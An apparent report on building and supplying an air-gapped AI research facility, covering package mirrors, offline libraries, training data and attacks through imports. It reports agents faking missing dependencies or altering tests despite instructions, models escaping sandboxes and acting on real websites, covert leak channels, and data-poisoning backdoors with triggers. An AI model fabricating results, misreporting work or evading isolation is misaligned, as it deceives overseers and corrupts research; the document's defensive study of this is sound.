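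Compilers matter again when a research library contains its own GPU code. *ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a failure with mmcv, a computer vision library that runs on PyTorch. Two agents installed mmcv, and PyTorch could detect their GPUs. But the experiment crashed when it tried to load mmcv's compiled GPU routines, because those must match the installed versions of both PyTorch and CUDA. Each agent had spent over ten minutes and installed more than 11 GB of software.

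Behind an air gap, an agent could fix this only if the facility had a matching prebuilt version of mmcv or the tools to compile one. Compiling it requires Nvidia's compiler and a compatible version of gcc. Nvidia's compiler normally stops with an error if gcc is too new, so a mirror with only the latest gcc could fail here too.

Wang and colleagues tested four agent setups on 44 machine-learning repositories, which averaged about 65 imports each. The agents made the GPU visible to the software in 80 to 93% of cases, but the repository's own program ran on one GPU in only 42 to 49%. The agents used 2025 models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models probably do better. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (Pan, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports a more recent test on 200 Python repositories, in which its system built an environment for 81.0% and achieved a successful setup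 for 59.3%.

Mirrors would prevent only some of these failures. *HerAgent* (2026) classified the records of failed setups and attributed 45.6% to incomplete dependencies, 17.5% to conflicts between dependencies, 6.3% to missing system tools, and 4.6% to incompatible compilers or runtimes. A good mirror would help with missing packages and tools, but an agent can still install packages that conflict with each other, even when every package it needs is available.

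### Iron Bank, Zarf and Spack

Defense programmers and scientists already supply software to disconnected systems. Iron Bank has especially tight controls on what goes into an image. A contributor submits a recipe and a list of the outside files it needs. The pipeline fetches the files, checks their hashes, builds the image and scans it for malware and known flaws. It then publishes the image with a signature and a list of its contents. To be accepted, an image must have an approved base image and continuing support from a vendor, an open-source community or a government body.

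Members of the Iron Bank team must also merge each change before the pipeline publishes it. A research facility that brought in ten new images a day could have a person review each one for an hour. Spending an hour on every new file uploaded to PyPI in 2025 would have required more than 1,300 reviewers working eight-hour days.

An image can be approved without anyone having read all its code. Approved vendors can submit finished images, which the pipeline only scans. *Value of Trusted Sources*, an essay on an individual's website, argues that Iron Bank's main benefit is that users know where an image came from. The pipeline rebuilds each image nightly from a fixed recipe, and each outside file has a recorded hash, but the file may still be a compiled program that is hard to inspect.

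Zarf is an open-source tool for moving complete applications into isolated networks. According to its early project page, it began with Naval Postgraduate School research on software for submarines. On a connected machine, a developer lists the container images, settings and other files an application needs, and Zarf packs them into one compressed file. Zarf can also sign the file and include a list of the software inside.

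A newly built cluster may have no server to load container images from. *Air-gapped Kubernetes deployments* describes how Zarf solves this on Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. Zarf splits a small image server into pieces that fit in the cluster's settings storage and reassembles them there. It then changes the addresses in the application's instructions to point to the new server instead of the internet.

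Packing software into a file and carrying it in would be a good way to install the facility's own services, such as its package mirror and job scheduler. It would be less useful for research, because the developer has to know what to pack beforehand. An agent that thinks of a new experiment later needs a mirror from which it can choose packages.

Spack, a package manager for scientific computing, comes closer to this. In *Using Spack on an "air-gapped" system at the labs*, Wilke (2019) asked how to use it on a restricted computer at Lawrence Livermore, and another user suggested a mirror, which stores the packages' source code. Spack's *Mirrors (mirrors.yaml)* explains how to make one with every package, a selection, or only what one environment needs. Staff can also add a cache of compiled packages, as Spack's *Mirrors and Binary Caches Tutorial* shows. Scientists inside the air gap can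 then combine packages in ways that nobody planned.

In the Spack example for a single environment, the solver runs on a remote machine and the user copies its list of packages to a connected machine. If the remote machine were behind an air gap, copying the list out would be return traffic. Staff can avoid this by running the solver outside the air gap with settings that match the machines inside.

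Spack also has its own dependencies. Spack's *Bootstrapping* shows a new installation that lacks clingo, the solver, and gpg, the program that checks signatures. By default, Spack downloads them when it first needs them. For an air-gapped system, staff have to make a separate mirror of these tools and carry it in first, because without the solver Spack can't work out what to install.

### When agents write what they lack

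An agent that can't get a package may be able to write its own. One ambitious public example is a C compiler that Claude wrote in early 2026. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini ran the project at Anthropic, with 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on shared code, each in its own container. Each agent claimed a task by creating a small text file, wrote and tested its code, merged it with the other agents' work, and then started another task.

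The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The agents wrote a compiler in 100,000 lines of Rust that depend only on the language's standard library. It can build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. The agents had no internet access at any point, so they could not look anything up or download a package. This was not an air gap, however, because the model ran as a paid online service.

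They did have GCC, the established free compiler. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug in the Linux kernel, Carlini had a program compile most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed, the bug was in the files Claude's compiler had compiled. This let the agents look for different bugs at the same time. An agent replacing a package it has never had would have no working version to compare against, though it might have the documentation or a set of tests.

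Claude's compiler was also not a full replacement for GCC. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn its output into a finished program, were buggy. It used GCC for a small part of the startup code on PC processors. The programs it compiled ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features often broke existing ones. Today's models are stronger and would probably do better.

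Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, reviewed the Claude C Compiler's code. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison (2026) highlights Lattner's view that rewriting existing software is becoming a job for AI, while design and judgment are becoming more important. Replacing a missing package is often this kind of rewriting, because people already know what the package should do.

At the compiler's average cost of 20 cents a line, a 2,000-line utility would cost about $400. If the real package will arrive the next morning, waiting is usually better. Writing a replacement makes more sense if the agent needs only a few functions from a large package, or if staff have refused to import the package because they don't trust it.

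An agent that cannot obtain a package may write a fake one and carry on as if it were real. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) gave agents software whose tests needed a package they could not obtain. In one case the package was on a company's private server, and in another the server's security certificate was not trusted. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a stand-in or changed the tests. With a simple agent program and no special precautions, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in all 16 of their runs.

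A rule against this did not reliably prevent it. In an earlier experiment with an existing setup tool, Matter told Qwen not to write replacements and to report the problem instead. Qwen still wrote replacements in 15 of 24 runs. One agent acknowledged the rule, then created a fake vendor package and described it as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

A fake package could ruin an experiment without causing an error. If a library for scoring answers is missing and the agent replaces it with a fake that marks every answer correct, a useless training method will appear to work. Other agents may then build on the result.

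Matter got much better results by combining three measures. The instructions specifically prohibited replacements, the agent had a tool for reporting the problem, and using that tool ended the run. Neither model cheated in any of its 16 runs. The reporting tool alone had no effect. Adding the same measures to two existing setup tools did not stop cheating until Matter also changed how the agents issued commands and, in one tool, gave new instructions that put less emphasis on passing tests. The experiments covered only two models and two kinds of missing package.

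An air-gapped facility could adapt the reporting tool to request imports. The agent would record the package it needs, pause the task until the package arrived, and could work on something else meanwhile. If the company allows replacements, the agent should label them clearly and test them against known results from the original package.

Some dependencies can't be replaced by an agent, however well it writes code. One example is firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. Nvidia's GPUs require Nvidia's signature on much of their firmware, so they would reject an agent's version even if it worked.

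Closed GPU libraries are a less absolute case, because an agent could write its own matrix multiplication routine to replace part of cuBLAS, and that might be enough for one experiment. But a general replacement would probably be slower, since Nvidia's engineers tune these libraries using unpublished knowledge of the hardware. The agent's routine would still need Nvidia's driver to run.

If a package includes a trained model or a table of measurements, an agent can write a program to read that file but can't recover the numbers without the file itself. Vendors also distribute some software only to registered customers, as in another of Matter's test cases. Staff have to obtain these files directly, ideally when the company buys the hardware, before any experiment depends on them.

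## Supplying papers, web pages and datasets from stored copies

An agent can sometimes write a substitute for a missing software package, but it can't recreate a paper published last week or the measurements in another laboratory's dataset. Behind an air gap, it has to find these in a library that staff have stocked in advance. All of arXiv and the text of one web crawl fit on a single 20 TB disk, so making the library easy to search and keeping it current will take more effort than storing it.

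### Building a research library

The first step is to turn the bulk copies into readable text. Programs often garble equations and tables when extracting them from a PDF, so it is better to start from the authors' source files where arXiv has them. The library should also link each paper to its code, its data, its later versions and the papers that cite it. In the earlier example, an agent was testing a paper that described its difficulty score in a single line. With these links, the agent could go straight to the older work that explains the score and to any later paper that reports a fault in it.

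The agents then need a search engine. A keyword index lists the documents that contain each word. It works well for error messages and function names, but it can miss a paper that describes the same idea in other words, such as "showing a model easy problems first" instead of "curriculum learning". A vector index handles this better. A small language model converts each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the agent's query in the same way, and the engine returns the passages whose lists are closest to the query's.

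Suppose the library holds 3 million papers, each split into 50 passages of about 270 tokens. At 1,024 two-byte numbers per passage, the vector index takes about 307 GB, which fits in the memory of one large server. A model with 300 million parameters could build it in about 27 hours on a single H800 chip. Adding the 2.14 billion pages of a web crawl, at five passages each, would take another 22 TB and about 2,000 chip-hours, less than four times the chip-hours of the small training run in the earlier example.

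The company's search engine would probably rank results worse than a commercial one at first, because commercial engines learn from what millions of people click. This matters less for agents than for people, since an agent can read fifty results in the time a person takes to read one. The company could record which documents led to successful experiments and rank those higher.

Every evening, a program outside the boundary would download the day's papers, follow the links in each one, and save the code, the blog posts and any dataset below a set size. Authors often correct their code after publication, so the program should check for changes after a week and again after a month. The library should keep every version with its date, because an agent trying to reproduce a result needs the code that produced it. The program should also copy the discussion pages where users of popular libraries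 report bugs, since these are the most likely place to find a fix for a recent error. The whole collection would then go in through the diode.

Following links won't catch files that an experiment downloads only when it runs. To find those, the company could have weaker agents set up the code from new public papers on ordinary connected machines, record every file the code fetches, and send all those files in. These agents would work only from published papers, so they would have no secret information.

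Agents request missing documents through the same queue they use for missing packages, and say how long they can wait and whether a substitute would do. A program merges duplicate requests and checks whether the library already has the item under another name. A person reviews the remaining requests and carries the list outside, where staff add the items to the next delivery.

Requests for papers can leak information through their titles, just as package requests can through package names. With 3 million papers to choose from, a compromised agent could spell out a one-page description of a training method in about 745 requests. A reviewer who only checked that each title looked harmless would approve them all. Requesting in bulk is safer, and the extra storage costs very little. If an agent wants one conference paper, the reviewer can request everything from that conference, which also hides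 which paper the agent wanted.

### What a stored copy leaves out

Stored copies lack the newest material until the next delivery. A day's wait for a paper seldom matters much, but a month-old web crawl is a poor guide to a new version of PyTorch. Staff could reduce this problem by copying a few thousand well-chosen sites every day and leaving the rest for the monthly crawl.

Pages behind logins are also missing, because a public crawler can collect only what is visible without an account. The company can get some of this material. A journal publisher may sell a licence that includes local copies, and a chip maker may let its customers save technical documents. Private chat groups, where researchers swap tips they never publish, are mostly inaccessible. Copying them would also mean taking what people wrote for a small group without asking them.

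Interactive sites don't work well as saved copies. A saved leaderboard contains the table the crawler captured, but an agent can't sort it by model size unless the page included model sizes. If the site's owners offer the underlying data, staff should import it and let the agents build their own tables.

The ability to ask authors questions is the hardest thing to replace behind an air gap. Papers often omit an important detail, such as the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model. A researcher with internet access would email the authors to ask. Staff could carry the question out of the facility, but asking would reveal that the company was trying the method, and perhaps what was going wrong.

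An agent can sometimes find a missing detail by experiment. Trying five learning rates in the example with the 8-billion-parameter model would take about 2,700 chip-hours and cost $4,000 to $8,000, which is affordable for one number. Experiments won't help if the paper doesn't explain how the data was cleaned, because there are too many possibilities to try.

A fixed copy has some advantages over the live web. The same search gives the same results next month, so researchers can repeat an experiment exactly. They can also remove pages that contain the answers to a test. Both are useful for training and evaluating models, where AI companies have gone furthest in replacing the live web.

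### OpenAI's offline web

OpenAI's most advanced models now browse and search a cached copy of the web during training, according to *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI announced the change on 23 October 2026 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which includes a section on "building an offline world". It intends to keep the models offline until it has better safeguards. Shortly before OpenAI took its training offline, people at AI laboratories were calling disconnection nearly unworkable, according to a TechCrunch report cited in *OpenAI odstřihla trénink AI od internetu* (Kurfürst, 2026).

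According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), a Chinese report, OpenAI saved a large number of real web pages and indexed them, creating a system that resembles the research library described above. Models practise searching and browsing on this collection, and OpenAI uses it for all reinforcement learning on its frontier models. The models can still run code and operate a computer, but each task has its own list of permitted tools, files and services.

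OpenAI began restricting its research systems in the summer, after models it was testing broke into Hugging Face. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately to decide whether it could safely resume. By mid-August, a significant number of these kinds of work were still waiting to move to new environments, and safety and alignment research had priority.

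On 20 September, a model in training got onto the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Constantin reports an 11-day pause, which fits her date of 20 September for the incident better than Reuters' date of 2 September.

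The clearest loss was time. Besides the 11 days, OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer, and it said the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". These losses came mostly from rebuilding a system that engineers had designed around a live connection, so a company that built an offline environment from the start would avoid some of them. They don't measure how much worse a stored web is than the real one once everything works.

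For training, the difference between stored and live pages may be small. A model can learn to search just as well from last spring's pages as from today's, and the trainers can choose questions that the stored pages answer. Academic researchers had already shown that a self-contained web is practical. 虎嗅网 gives the example of WebArena, a set of working sites that anyone can install, including a shop, a forum and a code-sharing platform. WebArena checks whether the model completed its task, for instance by looking for the code repository the model was supposed to create.

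Research agents can't choose their questions in this way. When an experiment fails, the agent needs the page that explains the failure, and that page may not have been saved. OpenAI's collection is therefore good evidence that models can practise on stored pages, but much weaker evidence that stored pages will answer questions that come up in new research.

### Anthropic's evaluations

Anthropic made a narrower change two weeks earlier, when it cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations, the tests it uses to measure what its models can do and how they behave. It did so because Claude had taken unwanted actions on real websites, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. The effects were minimal in the cases found so far. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA*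 (2026) reports that Anthropic had previously disconnected some of its riskiest cybersecurity tests, and that it will keep the wider ban until it has confirmed that its monitoring and safeguards can stop such behaviour.

How much an air gap limits an evaluation depends on what the evaluation measures. A mathematics test is unaffected, but a test of whether Claude can find and use current information needs pages to search, so Anthropic would have to supply stored or invented ones, or give up the test for now. Researchers also can't use a stored page to see exactly how Claude would treat a real organisation's website, although a convincing copy may come close, and nobody gets hurt if Claude misbehaves there.

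Anthropic also found that Claude's task was ambiguous or impossible in many of the cases it reviewed, and it observes that models given impossible tasks sometimes pursue strategies nobody wanted. The September incident at OpenAI fits this pattern. According to 虎嗅网, the model had to identify a person from biographical details and clues about a blog, and it looked for a way out only after its search tool found no match. A gap in the library can therefore cause a security problem as well as a delay. The request queue gives agents a permitted way to report that they can't find something. Like the reporting tool in Matter's experiments, it will probably work best if filing a request ends or pauses the task.

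### Sandboxes are not a sealed facility

Both companies isolated particular activities inside an organisation that is still connected to the internet. OpenAI's environment is not fully cut off. 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report, says OpenAI kept connections for performance measurements, logging and authentication, which checks who or what is asking for access. OpenAI's test agents gained limited internet access through flaws they found in nearly all of these services. The company has since patched its software and tightened its network rules.

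The people who work around the sandbox also have internet access. If a training task fails because a page is missing, an engineer can presumably download it the same day. In a sealed research network, the engineer may also be inside the boundary and have to wait for the next delivery. The agents in a sealed facility would also do the research itself, while the OpenAI rule covers models that are in training. Both companies wanted to stop their own models from acting on the outside world, rather than to keep their methods from a foreign state. That aim allows some connections that a state could exploit.

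OpenAI moved a very large and varied activity onto stored pages in a few months. A sealed facility could use the same kind of collection to train its models. The models' training data is a separate matter, because people outside the facility are still producing some of it.

### Training data by source

| Source | What comes in | How often | Does one-way delivery suffice? | What may have to leave |
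|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawls | Saved pages | Monthly | Yes | Nothing |
| Licensed collections | Archives and updates | Monthly or less | Yes | Usage reports or proof of deletion, if the contract requires them |
| Expert-written tasks | Problems, solutions and marking guides | Weekly | Yes, if the experts don't need the newest model | Instructions to the experts, and any model answers that they rate |
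| Feedback from product users | Conversations and ratings | Daily | Yes, for feedback on a released model | The new model or its answers, for feedback on a new model |
| Synthetic data | Only the material it starts from | Rarely | Yes | Nothing |

Web crawls are the easiest to supply. Developers already train on fixed copies because they need time to filter the pages and remove duplicates, and a final training run may then use the same data for months. Delivering new crawls monthly would therefore lose almost nothing. Filtering them outside the air gap would greatly reduce the volume to import, but the rules for choosing good training data are among the secrets a rival would most like to have. A company that wants to protect these rules should import whole crawls, which a 1 Gbit/s diode can carry, and filter them inside.

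Licensed collections, such as a newspaper's archive or a publisher's textbooks, are also easy to supply if the seller will hand over the files. Some sellers prefer to answer queries over the internet, which would require outbound traffic and reveal what the company was looking for. The contract may also require the company to report how much it uses or to prove that it has deleted certain material. A deletion notice can go in through the diode, and a person can bring out a signed statement that staff have complied. An auditor who insisted on seeing the data would have to inspect it inside the air gap.

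AI companies pay specialists such as mathematicians, doctors and programmers to write difficult problems, with solutions and marking guides. The finished problems are small files that can be brought into a sealed facility once a week. But a problem is only useful for training if the model sometimes fails it, so experts commonly test a draft on the model and make it harder if the model succeeds. This testing would require sending drafts into the facility and the newest model's answers out.

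The experts could test their drafts on an older, released model instead. Suppose the newest model, which is sealed, easily solves 60% of the problems that defeated the older one. To get 1,000 useful problems, the company would have to buy 2,500. At an assumed $500 each, the bill would rise from $500,000 to $1.25 million, a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing. The waste would grow as the sealed model improved relative to the released one. It would be largest in the fields where the new model had improved most, which may be the fields the company cares about.

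Experts also compare and correct a model's answers. Sending out thousands of the sealed model's best answers for marking would give an adversary material for training an imitation. The company could instead bring a few cleared experts into the building, or ask outside experts to write detailed marking guides for a model inside to apply. A marking guide works well for a proof or a medical diagnosis, but less well for a short story, because the expert may not know what is wrong with a story before reading it.

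Even a one-way flow of tasks reveals something about a company's plans, since somebody has to tell the experts what to write. Every contractor who sees a sudden order for 5,000 problems in protein chemistry can tell which field the company is moving into. The company could partly hide this by ordering a wider range of problems than it needs, but that would cost more.

Synthetic data, which the company's own models write, doesn't have to cross the outer boundary. A model can rewrite textbooks as exercises, or invent programming problems and check its solutions by running them. The library already holds the source material this requires, and the package mirror holds the programs that test the results, such as compilers and proof checkers. Periodic deliveries of new human writing would still be useful, because a model that learns mainly from its own output may repeat its own errors and habits.

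Synthetic data causes a problem at the inner boundary. If the frontier model generates the data inside the weight enclave, the data must leave the enclave before experiments in the wider network can use it. A dataset of a trillion tokens takes up about 4 TB as plain text, twice as much as the weights of a trillion-parameter model. An outbound bandwidth limit high enough to let the dataset out would also let the weights out. The company would have to move large datasets on encrypted disks, as the SL5 draft already requires for big transfers out of an enclave, or generate them with a weaker model in the wider network.

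### Learning from live users

Feedback from users is easy to import. People use a released model on ordinary connected servers, and the company records their ratings, their corrections and whether they kept the code the model wrote. Where its privacy terms allow, it can send each day's records through the diode that night. Nightly delivery adds little delay, because some of the most useful signals, such as whether a programmer later had to undo the model's work, take days to appear anyway.

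These records describe only the released model, so to learn how people react to its newest model, the company has to let people use it. It could keep the weights inside and pass conversations across the boundary in both directions, but an air gap removes that kind of live connection. Or it could copy the weights to public servers, where a thief has a better chance of reaching them.

On a connected network, a company could collect people's reactions to the model's answers, adjust the model and have the new version on its servers the next day. With a sealed facility, each round would involve a formal export of the weights. If approving and moving the new version takes a day, collecting feedback a week, importing it another day and training three days, the company would complete about 30 rounds a year instead of 365. Each round could draw on a week of conversations, so the company would have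 enough data, but it would have fewer chances to change the model and see how people respond.

The company could train on each batch for longer to get more from it, but as the model changes, the old answers become less like the ones it would now give. A standard correction multiplies each old answer's weight by the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. Each probability is a product over every token in the answer, so small differences compound. If the new model gives every token in a 1,000-token answer a probability 0.1% higher, the ratio is 1.001^1000, or about 2.7. At 1% higher, it is about 21,000, and that single answer would outweigh most of the others. Trainers usually cap the ratio to prevent this, but the model then learns less from the capped answers than it would from fresh ones.

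A better use of a delayed batch is to train a *reward model*, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Inside the facility, it can then score new answers from the newest model thousands of times a day without any users. This replaces a live service with a stored one, as an internal search engine does for web search.

The substitute gets worse as the new model moves away from the old one. The reward model was trained on answers that people saw, so it may misjudge a style of answer that no released model has given. Training also pushes the new model towards whatever earns high scores, even when the scores are wrong. If people tend to rate confident answers highly, the new model may learn to sound confident when it is wrong. Complaints might expose this within a day or two on a connected network, but in the sealed facility it could go unnoticed until the next release, after weeks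 of further training in the wrong direction. Staff panels inside the boundary could catch the obvious cases, though a few hundred employees of an AI company are a poor sample of its customers.

Doing the fast learning outside the facility may be most practical. A released model is already on public servers, so adjusting it there from day to day adds little risk to its weights. The company would send the conversations and results into the facility, where agents would use them to improve the reward model for the next generation. A thief who broke into the public servers could learn how the company tunes its products, so the company would have to avoid using its newest tuning methods there.

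Research on how to learn from users could mostly be done inside the air gap. Agents could test new methods on simulated users, which are models trained on past conversations to react as people did. Methods that failed this test would probably not be worth trying on real users. The rest would still need a trial with real people, which the company could run on the released model at the next update if it was willing to expose the methods on a connected system.

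## Checking what enters for malicious code and poisoned data

Everything in the facility's daily delivery, from packages to training data, comes from people the company doesn't control. A data diode makes the weights very hard to steal, but it doesn't stop an attack that does its damage inside the facility.

### What a slow leak can carry

Suppose an attacker has code running in the sealed research network and has found a hidden way to send data out at 1 kilobit per second (kbit/s). The diode blocks replies along its own path, but nobody can rule out other paths. The table shows how long different secrets would take to leak at that speed and at one bit per second.

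| Secret | Size | At 1 kbit/s | At 1 bit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 2 TB | About 500 years | About 500,000 years |
| Weights of an 8-billion-parameter model | 16 GB | 4 years | 4,000 years |
| Code and results from many experiments | 1 GB | 93 days | 250 years |
| Note describing a training method | 10 KB | 80 seconds | 22 hours |

The size of the largest models protects them well. Stealing 2 TB would take at least a century if the company kept the combined rate of all hidden channels below about 5 kbit/s. For stealing the note to take a year, the company would have to keep that rate below one bit every six and a half minutes, and it could probably never confirm that it had done so.

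An attacker can sabotage the research without any way to send data out across the air gap. They can decide beforehand what the malicious code or data should do, and may be able to judge whether it worked from the quality of the company's next model.

### Attacks that crossed air gaps

In 2008, the Agent.BTZ worm spread through US military systems on USB drives. Antipov (2026), in *Четырнадцать месяцев позора Пентагона после похода за флешками в соседний ларек*, traces the infection to a trip to a nearby stall for flash drives and says the Pentagon's embarrassment lasted fourteen months. LampLighter (2026), in *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives*, relays a report in The Register that pilots had used infected drives to plan missions in Afghanistan.

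Stuxnet, which became public in 2010, showed that malware can destroy equipment on an isolated network. It got into Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz on a USB drive, according to CPO Magazine. It then ran the centrifuges at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) reviewed all 17 sets of malware then known to target air-gapped networks. All of them did some form of spying, and even Stuxnet collected information about engineering projects. All used USB drives to carry data in and out. They all targeted Windows, according to SecurityWeek, and most relied on malicious shortcuts or on files that run automatically when somebody plugs in a drive.

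That record is fairly encouraging for a facility that runs Linux, takes its deliveries through a diode and never lets a used disk leave, because stolen data could not get out on a drive. But it includes only attacks that somebody noticed, and malware that keeps copying itself onto drives is probably easier to notice than malware that stays on one network and spoils results.

Attackers have kept using drives since ESET's review. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes a group called GoldenJackal that stole data from European governments' isolated systems at least three times. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) analyses a North Korean campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. One of the campaign's tools hides commands on a USB drive. When somebody plugs the drive into an isolated computer,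 malware there runs the commands and saves the results, including stolen data, to the drive. Staff who use the drive to bring files in then unknowingly carry the results out to an infected internet-connected computer, which collects them.

A recent case in Japan shows that a scanning rule may achieve little. BenLurkin (2026), in *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army*, reposted a Newsweek summary of an investigation by the newspaper Nikkei. Japan's army received eight USB drives during earthquake relief in March 2024, and six carried the same malware. Staff were supposed to scan outside drives on receipt and again during use, but nobody found the infection until February 2025, when a soldier reported a slow computer. By then, staff had connected the drives to more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data. Antipov (2026), in *Вирус из Китая проник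 в закрытую систему японской армии через обычный USB-накопитель*, blames the military for breaking its own security rules.

An infection can last much longer than that. Antipov (2026) reports in *Китайские хакеры 10 лет шпионили внутри изолированной сети* that Chinese hackers in Operation Highland spied inside an isolated network for ten years before anyone noticed.

The closest precedent for sabotaging research is malware from 2005, which predates Stuxnet. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes how it altered high-precision calculation programs as a computer loaded them, using 101 rules to find and change pieces of code. One of the changes introduced small, systematic errors into the results. The programs that best matched its targets were for simulating crashes, designing buildings and modelling water flow. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, writes that a state almost certainly made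 it, probably the United States, and that its target was Iran.

A scientist who repeated a calculation on an uninfected computer would have noticed the error, but fast16 spread to other machines on the same network, so they could give the same wrong answer. One of fast16's main files had been in VirusTotal, a public malware collection, for nearly a decade when SentinelLABS published its analysis. Only one scanner had flagged it, and with limited confidence.

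Similar code in a sealed research network could slightly lower the score of every experiment that used a promising training method. The agents would then drop the method. No data would have to leave the network, so a monitor on outgoing traffic would detect nothing unusual.

### Compromised packages

Since 2025, attackers have repeatedly put malicious code into widely used software packages. Usually they steal a developer's password or publishing key and release a new version under the developer's name. A mirror that updates every night could easily copy such a version before the repository removes it. The table lists four cases and what the same code would probably have done in a sealed network.

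| Compromised package | What the code did | Likely effect in a sealed network |
|---|---|---|
| Nx, a build tool on npm (August 2025) | Collected passwords and keys, uploaded them to public pages, and tried to make the computer shut down | The upload fails, but the shutdown command could still work |
| chalk, debug and other npm packages (September 2025) | Redirected cryptocurrency payments in web browsers | None, because nobody makes such payments there |
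| Hundreds of npm packages, through the Shai-Hulud worm (November 2025) | Stole keys and used them to infect more packages, but tried to delete the user's files if it could not get working access | The theft fails, which could set off the deletion |
| LiteLLM, a Python library for calling AI models (March 2026) | Collected keys and tried to spread through computing clusters | It could spread inside but could not send the keys out |

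Isolation would have defeated the main purpose of all four attacks, because the attackers needed a connection to collect money or passwords. But the Shai-Hulud worm could have done more harm inside the sealed network than on an ordinary computer, where it would have found the access it needed and left the files alone. An attacker who knew the target was sealed would write something closer to fast16.

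Package malware can also use AI agents. The Nx code looked for AI coding assistants on the victim's computer and told them to search for files that might contain secrets. In a research facility, an agent controls every machine that runs experiments, so malicious code could try this on many capable agents.

### Poisoned training data

Data can carry an attack even if it contains no program. A *backdoor* in a model is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can create one by publishing web pages that link the trigger to the behaviour and waiting for a developer to train a model on them. Ordinary tests will probably miss the backdoor, because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

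*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training data, which would be impractical for the largest models. The researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. They also varied the amount of clean data in some cases and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

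The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured perplexity, or how unpredictable the model's output is, and counted an increase of 50 as a success. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 in all the models by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this did not weaken the attack. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example.

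For the largest model, 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data. At four bytes per token, that is about 1.7 MB, a millionth of the facility's daily delivery.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They point out that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. A company that imports expert-written problems every week should probably worry about this route more than the web, because one contractor could easily supply a few hundred examples.

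The study has limits. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) emphasises that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that frontier models have far more than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

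Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an agent download a program from the attacker's website and run it. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1% of them poisoned. They also included the later training, putting each model through three clean stages to make it an agent that types commands into a computer.

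One version of the trigger was an ordinary file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily occur on Anthropic's own machines. The researchers tried each request 32 times and counted it as a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, did so for 92.7% of requests, the middle model for 51.9% and the smallest for 13.1%. When the trigger was an odd string of characters, the largest model issued the command for only 10.5% of requests. Without a trigger, the models almost never issued it, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability.

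Poison written as ordinary prose worked far better than imitation conversations in which an assistant issued the command. With the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded on the largest model 92.7% of the time using prose and 3.2% using conversations. The prose documents looked like technical notes and stated that the trigger calls for the command. Such notes are harder to screen out because they look much like millions of real ones.

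But achieving 92.7% took about half a million poisoned documents, far more than 250. Hu and colleagues also tried the odd-string trigger with 2,500 documents, and the agent issued the command for 1.4% of requests. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored lower, at 0.8%. So it is still unclear how many documents a reliable backdoor of this kind needs, and nobody has published a test at frontier scale.

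In a sealed network, the command would fail because the agent could not reach the attacker's website. The attempt would also help the defenders, since an agent that tries to download a program from an unknown address is easy to spot. But a command that deleted files or changed a setting would not need a connection. Hu and colleagues tested only one fixed command, and leave open whether an attacker could plant subtler behaviour, such as adding a different flaw to each program the agent writes.

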